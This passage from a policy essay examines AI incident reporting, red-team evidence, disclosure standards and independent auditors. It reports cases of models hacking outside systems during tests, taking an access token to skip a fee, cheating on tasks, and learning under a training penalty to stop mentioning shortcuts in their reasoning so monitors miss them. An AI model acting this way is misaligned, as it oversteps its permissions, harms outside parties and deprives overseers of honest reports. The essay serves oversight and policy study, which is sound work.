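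A reporting deadline would therefore have made little difference. Anthropic reported the tip nine or ten days after discovering it, which is within California's limit but longer than New York's and the one week that the Future of Life Institute proposed. Even a report on the day of discovery would have come more than two months after the tip. The state laws' deadlines would not have applied anyway, because the tip was not a "critical safety incident". To shorten the delay much, a rule would have to make developers check their records more often.

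Another incident took Anthropic even longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a hacking test. The company missed the incident in a July search, but staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company found the January incident because it had kept the records and an outsider was about to read them.

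The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In another, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it. Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee. Anthropic concluded that most of the models involved had worked around an obstacle when they should have stopped, and described the real-world impact as minimal.

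Small failures like these are useful because they show a pattern before it causes serious harm. A law that covers only deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses would leave them out. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies involved and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The company made the changes itself, and no new rule appears to have followed the briefing.

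### A training error that hid cheating

AI models that cheat often write down what they are doing as they reason, which makes it easier for a monitor to catch them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave an example of how a developer can lose this advantage by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning, so the model could avoid some of it by no longer mentioning the shortcuts.

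*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model. Words associated with cheating became 61 percent less common during the run, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

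Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty did not take the model's reasoning into account. In that run, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before. The comparison is fairly good evidence that the penalty in the affected run caused the model to stop mentioning cheating, but both that run and the sample of models were small. Google did not use the affected run in any model it released.

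Google found the problem itself, and no rule appears to have required it to publish a mistake in a small training run. Google used the results to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The passage Cheng quotes gives no date for the run, so it doesn't show how quickly Google reported the problem.

Of the four cases, this one best fits the argument about unlisted risks. An official who wanted less cheating might well have required developers to report how often their models mentioned cheating, and the faulty run would have looked like a success on that measure. Google's disclosure warned other developers about a mistake they could easily make, and warned rule-writers that this measure could reward that mistake.

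### Warnings that changed little

Before its July incidents, Anthropic had published warnings about the behaviour behind them. The two main problems it identified were that the models played down evidence that they were on the real internet and recklessly continued tasks that could cause harm. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. For example, Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' passwords and other credentials, and in a business test Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and then found excuses for doing it.

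These disclosures did not prevent the incidents. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. It had never tried a hacking test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. The company knew about the behaviour and had told the public, but neither the company nor its readers understood what it could lead to.

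METR had also published a warning in a May 2026 report. URIBurner's summary of it, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, states that at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks lasting eight hours or more involved cheating. About 25 of the 44 incidents that METR analysed involved deception. Two months later, OpenAI gave impossible tasks to agents that could reach one another, and the agents tried to cheat on a very large scale.

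The important warning is easier to pick out in hindsight than it was in May, when it appeared among hundreds of pages about other models and other faults. More disclosure would make such warnings even harder to pick out unless governments hired people who could read the reports and decide which faults needed attention. The toy model leaves out this step, which may be the hardest of the four conditions to meet.

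Early reports can also be wrong. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after experiments on the transcripts, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. When the company edited the evidence to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed.

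An official who read only the July account might have required better network settings and nothing more. That is a reason to require a quick first report and a fuller one later. Waiting for certainty would have delayed other companies, which needed to check their own systems immediately. According to the AI news site The Decoder, METR has similarly suggested that narrow early investigations could supply basic facts while fuller ones take weeks or months.

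### Dangers that outsiders found first

Britain's AI Security Institute learned from its own hacking test what Mythos 5 might do on the open internet, without waiting for Anthropic to disclose it. The model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and some affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on August 4, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on October 23.

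The government testers had given the model a set task and measured a listed danger. They had also let it use the internet, as they normally did at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. They found the behaviour because they had access to the model and examined what it did. Requiring Anthropic to report its findings could not have produced this result, because Anthropic's checks before release had missed how serious the problem was.

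In another case, Google's Gemini model guessed login details during a security test in May and got into the websites of three real companies. Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to Bot Mutiny, and it became public in September. Google said the model had stopped each time. Here, someone at Google presumably knew what had happened, so the government could have learned of it months earlier if Google had had a duty to report it.

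A danger may also go unnoticed because nobody has invented the right test. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make its reasoning less useful to a monitor. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this ability, did not yet exist. Neither a prescribed test nor a duty to disclose findings would have revealed it. Someone had to create the benchmark first, and that could have been a developer, a government or an independent researcher.

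### What a legal duty could add

The disclosures in the four cases were largely voluntary. California's law did not require companies to publish thousands of agents' messages or the details of a faulty training run. The cases therefore show what some companies will choose to disclose, often under heavy public pressure after the July attack, but not what a law would add.

A duty to disclose would probably help most with cases like the Gemini break-ins, where a company knows about an incident and says nothing. It could also make the reports companies already publish less useful. Anthropic's September account includes damaging admissions about its testing and its first explanation of the incidents. A lawyer who expected a regulator to use each sentence as evidence might cut those admissions. The company has promised to keep publishing such findings and to set clear criteria for doing so, but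 it can change that policy.

Drug companies posted the results of some kinds of trial far more often once a law required it, which gives some reason to expect better reporting from AI companies under a legal duty to disclose risks. But the Food and Drug Administration knew that those trials existed. An AI regulator cannot notice that a report is missing if it has never imagined the danger, so it would need whistleblowers, access to records or tests of its own.

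Lawmakers cannot list unknown dangers, so they have to specify the kinds of events that companies must report. The Future of Life Institute's category of unforeseen capabilities is broad, but a company could argue that it had expected a capability and so did not have to report it. Lawmakers could require reports of events that are easier to check, such as a model reaching a system outside its test, affecting people outside the company or tampering with its own records.

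The attack on Hugging Face would have met all of these conditions. The false police tip would have met the condition about affecting outsiders, even though the model's instructions did not forbid it. Mythos Preview's hacking ability, shown by the flaws it found, would not by itself have met any of them, so a law would need a separate duty to report large jumps in ability. Google's training error would not have met any either, because it harmed nobody and stayed inside a small experiment. Other developers would still have had to rely on Google to publish it.

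## What must a report contain, and who should check it?

A government can let developers choose their own tests and still decide what they must report about them. Under this reporting standard, a developer could run the novice hacking test however it liked, but it would have to give enough detail for an outsider to judge the result. Officials would not have to write tasks that soon go out of date, and developers would find it harder to present a weak test as a strong one. But developers could still run weak tests, and someone would have to check that their reports were true.

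### What a reader needs to know

A reader of the hacking test's results would need at least the following information.

| What the developer should report | Why it matters in the hacking test |
|---|---|
| The model version and its safeguards | A finished product may refuse to help with hacking, although the same model helps readily once someone gets past its safeguards |
| The risk and the imagined attacker | A model that is little use to a teenager with a free weekend could still help a gang with months to spare |
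| The testers' skills and interests | Beginners may miss a weakness that an expert would find, and testers who hope for more work from the developer may prefer not to find one |
| Their access and instructions | Testers who have only a chat window cannot discover what the model does when it can run code |
| The elicitation | A low score may mean that the model is poor at hacking or that the testers used poor prompts |
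| The number of attempts and the time spent | Ten failures are much weaker evidence than 1,000 |
| The scoring | A "success" could be any answer at all or a working attack |
| The full spread of results | An average success rate of 5 percent could hide one target on which every attempt works |
| Outliers and odd behaviour | One success in 1,000 attempts may be the most important finding |
| What the testers left out | A reader may otherwise assume that a danger nobody tested is absent |
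| What changed afterwards | The developer may have fixed the flaw, or retrained the model so much that the result no longer applies |

Government testers want much of the same information. Canada's industry department, ISED, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* in a series by an international network of public testing bodies. The paper lists the minimum that evaluators should report: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. It also recommends a margin of error for almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 percent, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

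Feffer and colleagues want developers to disclose the instructions too, or at least describe their main features. Their simulations showed how much instructions can change a success rate. They identified 13 features that vary between exercises, including the definition of harm, the testers' incentives and the time limit, which ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. They call results without the instructions "uninterpretable". That is about right for a low success rate, but too strong for a successful attack, which proves that a weakness exists whatever instructions the testers had.

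### How much does a failed attack prove?

A reader can use the number of failed attempts to calculate a rough upper limit on the attack success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the upper limit on *p* at 95 percent confidence, which is about 3/*n*. With no successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, and with none in 1,000, about 0.3 percent. If a developer reports only "no successful attacks", readers can't tell which limit applies.

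Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used this statistical rule to show that a clean result is good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. About 300 prompts are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, but ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes almost 30,000 prompts. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts and would miss a failure that rare 81 percent of the time. Kaur wants developers to admit that a clean result cannot rule out the rarest dangers and to rely on other kinds of evidence for them.

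The calculation assumes independent attempts, but testers often write many versions of the same request. Suppose 1,000 prompts are 40 requests written in 25 versions each, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 1,000 prompts count as about 294 independent ones. The limit then rises from 0.3 percent to about 1 percent.

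Skilled testers violate the assumption much more, because they use each refusal to decide what to try next. Kaur therefore counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 messages. If that campaign fails, the true success rate for similar campaigns could still be as high as 95 percent by the same formula. Five separate failed campaigns would lower that limit only to 45 percent.

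Expert testing is still useful. A good team's failure to break a model is far more informative than a single failed prompt, but the reader has to know how good the team is. A developer can find out by asking the team to attack a model the developer already knows is unsafe. Suppose the team breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptably safe ones. If it then fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. If the team still breaks 90 percent of unsafe models but also breaks 85 percent of acceptably safe ones, its failure reduces those odds by only a third.

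According to Kaur, developers routinely build unsafe reference models, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them. The success rate against safe models is harder to estimate. A new model may also recognise the test and behave better than the reference model did, and the team's failed attempts would then be less reassuring than its record suggests. Even so, someone worried about a determined attacker would probably learn more from five failed campaigns by a team with a known record than from 10,000 failed prompts.

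### What developers have reported so far

The most detailed public standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities is probably STREAM, which covers chemical and biological risks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. The criteria cover the threat, how the test is built and scored, elicitation, the results, comparison with human performance, and interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

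For full credit on one of the more demanding criteria, a developer must state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which science graduates without specialist training score 60 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scored lower would probably lack expert skill. A developer that had committed to this figure in advance would find it harder to explain away a score of 70 percent.

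STREAM applies to written benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for red-teaming or for trials that measure how much a model helps people. For example, its criteria do not cover how long attackers kept trying. STREAM also grades only the reporting, not the test itself, so a developer could get full marks for an honest description of a bad test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, the three researchers settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven.

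Individual tests scored below this combined figure. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, and Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23. Google DeepMind managed at most five of 19. None of the three companies gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete result that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

One omission could easily have misled readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a virology test, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designers asked both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

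Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, so the average report was probably worse. All three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, and the researchers had helped write the standard. The study is therefore better evidence of what the reports lacked than of how well developers would do if they knew the criteria in advance.

Other reviews found similar gaps. Kaur looked at nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. Even exact figures can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those responses were harmful, a figure closer to what a customer would want to know.

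*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) examined the first ability score in each of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations for details that help a reader judge whether the model had already seen the test questions. System cards disclosed the least. The paper attributes this to lack of space, since a card may cover dozens of tests, but that is a poor excuse for a document that can run to hundreds of pages and link to an appendix.

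Transparency in general may also have declined. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which covers much more than testing, fell from 58 to about 41 out of 100 in a year. Part of the fall probably came from new questions and newly graded companies. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports for the index scored considerably higher, so scores partly reflect how much effort a company puts into reporting.

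### When does a reporting form become a required test?

A reporting rule differs from a testing requirement if a developer can truthfully answer "not done" without breaking it. If officials ask for, say, a score with the safeguards switched off and won't accept that answer, the developer has to run the test. METR's suggested questions about Cybench could have had this effect.

STREAM mostly avoids this problem. A developer that has not compared its model with people can explain why the comparison would be unsuitable or impractical and offer a different one. Kaur's template is more prescriptive and has 22 fields. A developer could complete most of them with figures calculated from its existing records, but one field requires the success rate of types of attack held back from the main test. A developer that had held none back would have to run new tests to complete it.

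A little prescription of this kind may be worthwhile. If legislators consider a test without safeguards essential, they should require it openly, so that companies and the public can debate it. A requirement hidden in a reporting form is harder to challenge and easier for officials to extend.

A detailed form can also make a weak test look rigorous. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for organising published test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing, and that a fixed format can entrench one group's idea of a complete evaluation. ISED also warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming. A short compulsory form would reduce these risks, especially if it accepted "not done" with a reason and left space for unexpected findings.

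### Who should see what?

Publishing everything would let the most people look for mistakes, but it would give attackers working methods and rivals commercial secrets. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed sending different information to different readers. Only governments would receive details of how a company trains and deploys its models, such as the data and computing power it uses. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive test results, accounts of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards.

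Under this proposal, a developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own, which gives companies a reason to take part. To protect their reputations, companies could leave their names off reports to rivals, but governments would normally know who had sent them. But a company that refused to contribute would miss warnings, which could harm its customers. An urgent warning about a flaw that many models share should therefore go to every developer.

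Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, gave the public a much smaller role. But public reports have already been useful in California, where an outside group compared OpenAI's promises with its system card and alleged a violation. Officials are also more likely to act on a report if journalists and voters can read it.

Most of what a reader needs would reveal few secrets. A rival can't copy a model just from knowing that eight security experts attacked it for three weeks. Successful prompts and descriptions of unpatched flaws are more sensitive. ISED recommends sending jailbreak methods securely to the developer or to trusted government bodies, and giving the public a general description that attackers cannot use to reconstruct them. It also advises evaluators to keep many test questions private.

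Combining these proposals gives a workable division:

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| The public | The attacker, testers, effort, scoring, spread of results, gaps and later changes, with a general description of any serious weakness |
| Other developers and independent experts | Also enough detail about new dangers and failed safeguards to check other models |
| Government and the model's developer | Also working attacks, full records and, for government, confidential details of training |

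The public version has to be trustworthy even when the developer leaves something out. STREAM takes a reasonable approach by letting a developer withhold sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. STREAM also accepts example questions with the dangerous parts blacked out, as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is.

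### Auditors and the people who pay them

A developer could fill in every field of a reporting form with false answers. The advocacy group ARI criticised SB 53 for lacking any systematic way to verify compliance. It also pointed out that a company could state in its plan that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks. Nor does the law require a company that discovers such a risk to reduce it. ARI quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which had warned legislators that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification.

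Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a profession of independent auditors who would check a developer's claims using confidential information, including training processes, internal records and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. They would also choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, and their conclusions would expire when the company made important changes.

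The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's claims. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but audits at the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second for the leading companies in the near term.

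There may not be enough auditors even for the lower levels. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but Bramwell (2026) objected in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. An inexperienced auditor could still confirm that a test took place, but judging whether the testers tried hard enough requires someone who could have done the testing.

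Two exercises in 2026 give some idea of what close inspection can achieve. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company did not know about. The second exercise was the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

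The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Charnock and colleagues want these evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could remove sensitive information from the reports, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluators would tell readers whether the missing material affected their conclusions.

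Critics doubt that evaluators would stay independent after months in a company's offices. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quoted the law professor Lilian Edwards, who called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expected decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, agreed that friendships with staff would make criticism harder. But he said auditors need access to people more than to documents, because nobody can make sense of a million files alone. Rotating evaluators between companies would help keep them independent, although each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

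Developers already have considerable control over outside testing. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that developers' external reviewers were not truly independent. According to the institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI had the final say over which parts of an outside evaluator's findings went into its system cards.

Money creates a similar problem, since an auditor hired by a developer may fear losing the contract after a harsh report. Pollution control provides good evidence for this worry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level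 was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payments alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a red-team exercise. Still, AI regulators could copy the whole arrangement by charging developers a fee, assigning the auditors and repeating a sample of their tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend some similar protections, including rules against shopping for a favourable auditor and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Licensing assessors, as the FRONTIER Act would, might exclude the worst, but licensed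 assessors would still have a reason to please their clients.

### Checks that don't depend on an auditor

Independent researchers can check a developer's claims without a contract, but this may break the developer's terms of service. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. This protection would prevent some lawsuits and account bans, but it wouldn't give outsiders access to a version of the model without safeguards. A law would have to require that access separately, and probably limit it to people vetted by the government or an independent body.

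Kolt and colleagues suggest a different protection, for developers. A company would not face legal liability for reporting a danger. This could encourage companies to test and report more, but legislators would have to write the protection narrowly. If it also covered the danger itself, a company could avoid responsibility for serious harm by disclosing the risk beforehand.

Government officials can also ask questions. An official who reads that nobody broke into the practice network might ask how many people tried, whether any had succeeded against an earlier model, and whether the company had run other hacking tests that it left out. The last question is especially useful because it makes selective reporting riskier. A company can leave an embarrassing test out of a summary without lying, but it would have to make a false statement to deny that the test exists. *Expanding External Access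 To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers tell outside evaluators, at a minimum, whether their internal tests produced conflicting results.

Officials can easily ask for information, but they need the legal power to demand an answer and enough expertise to recognise a bad one. Kolt and colleagues add that officials must be able to keep the information secure, since a government archive of working attacks would attract spies. They also want penalties for companies that misreport deliberately or negligently.

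Employees may be the only people who know that a company has hidden a result or stopped a test early. That makes whistleblowers valuable, but a government can't control when they come forward, and an employee may not know that a missing result matters. Legal protection should at least cover everyone likely to see the evidence, including the outside testers whom California's law leaves out.
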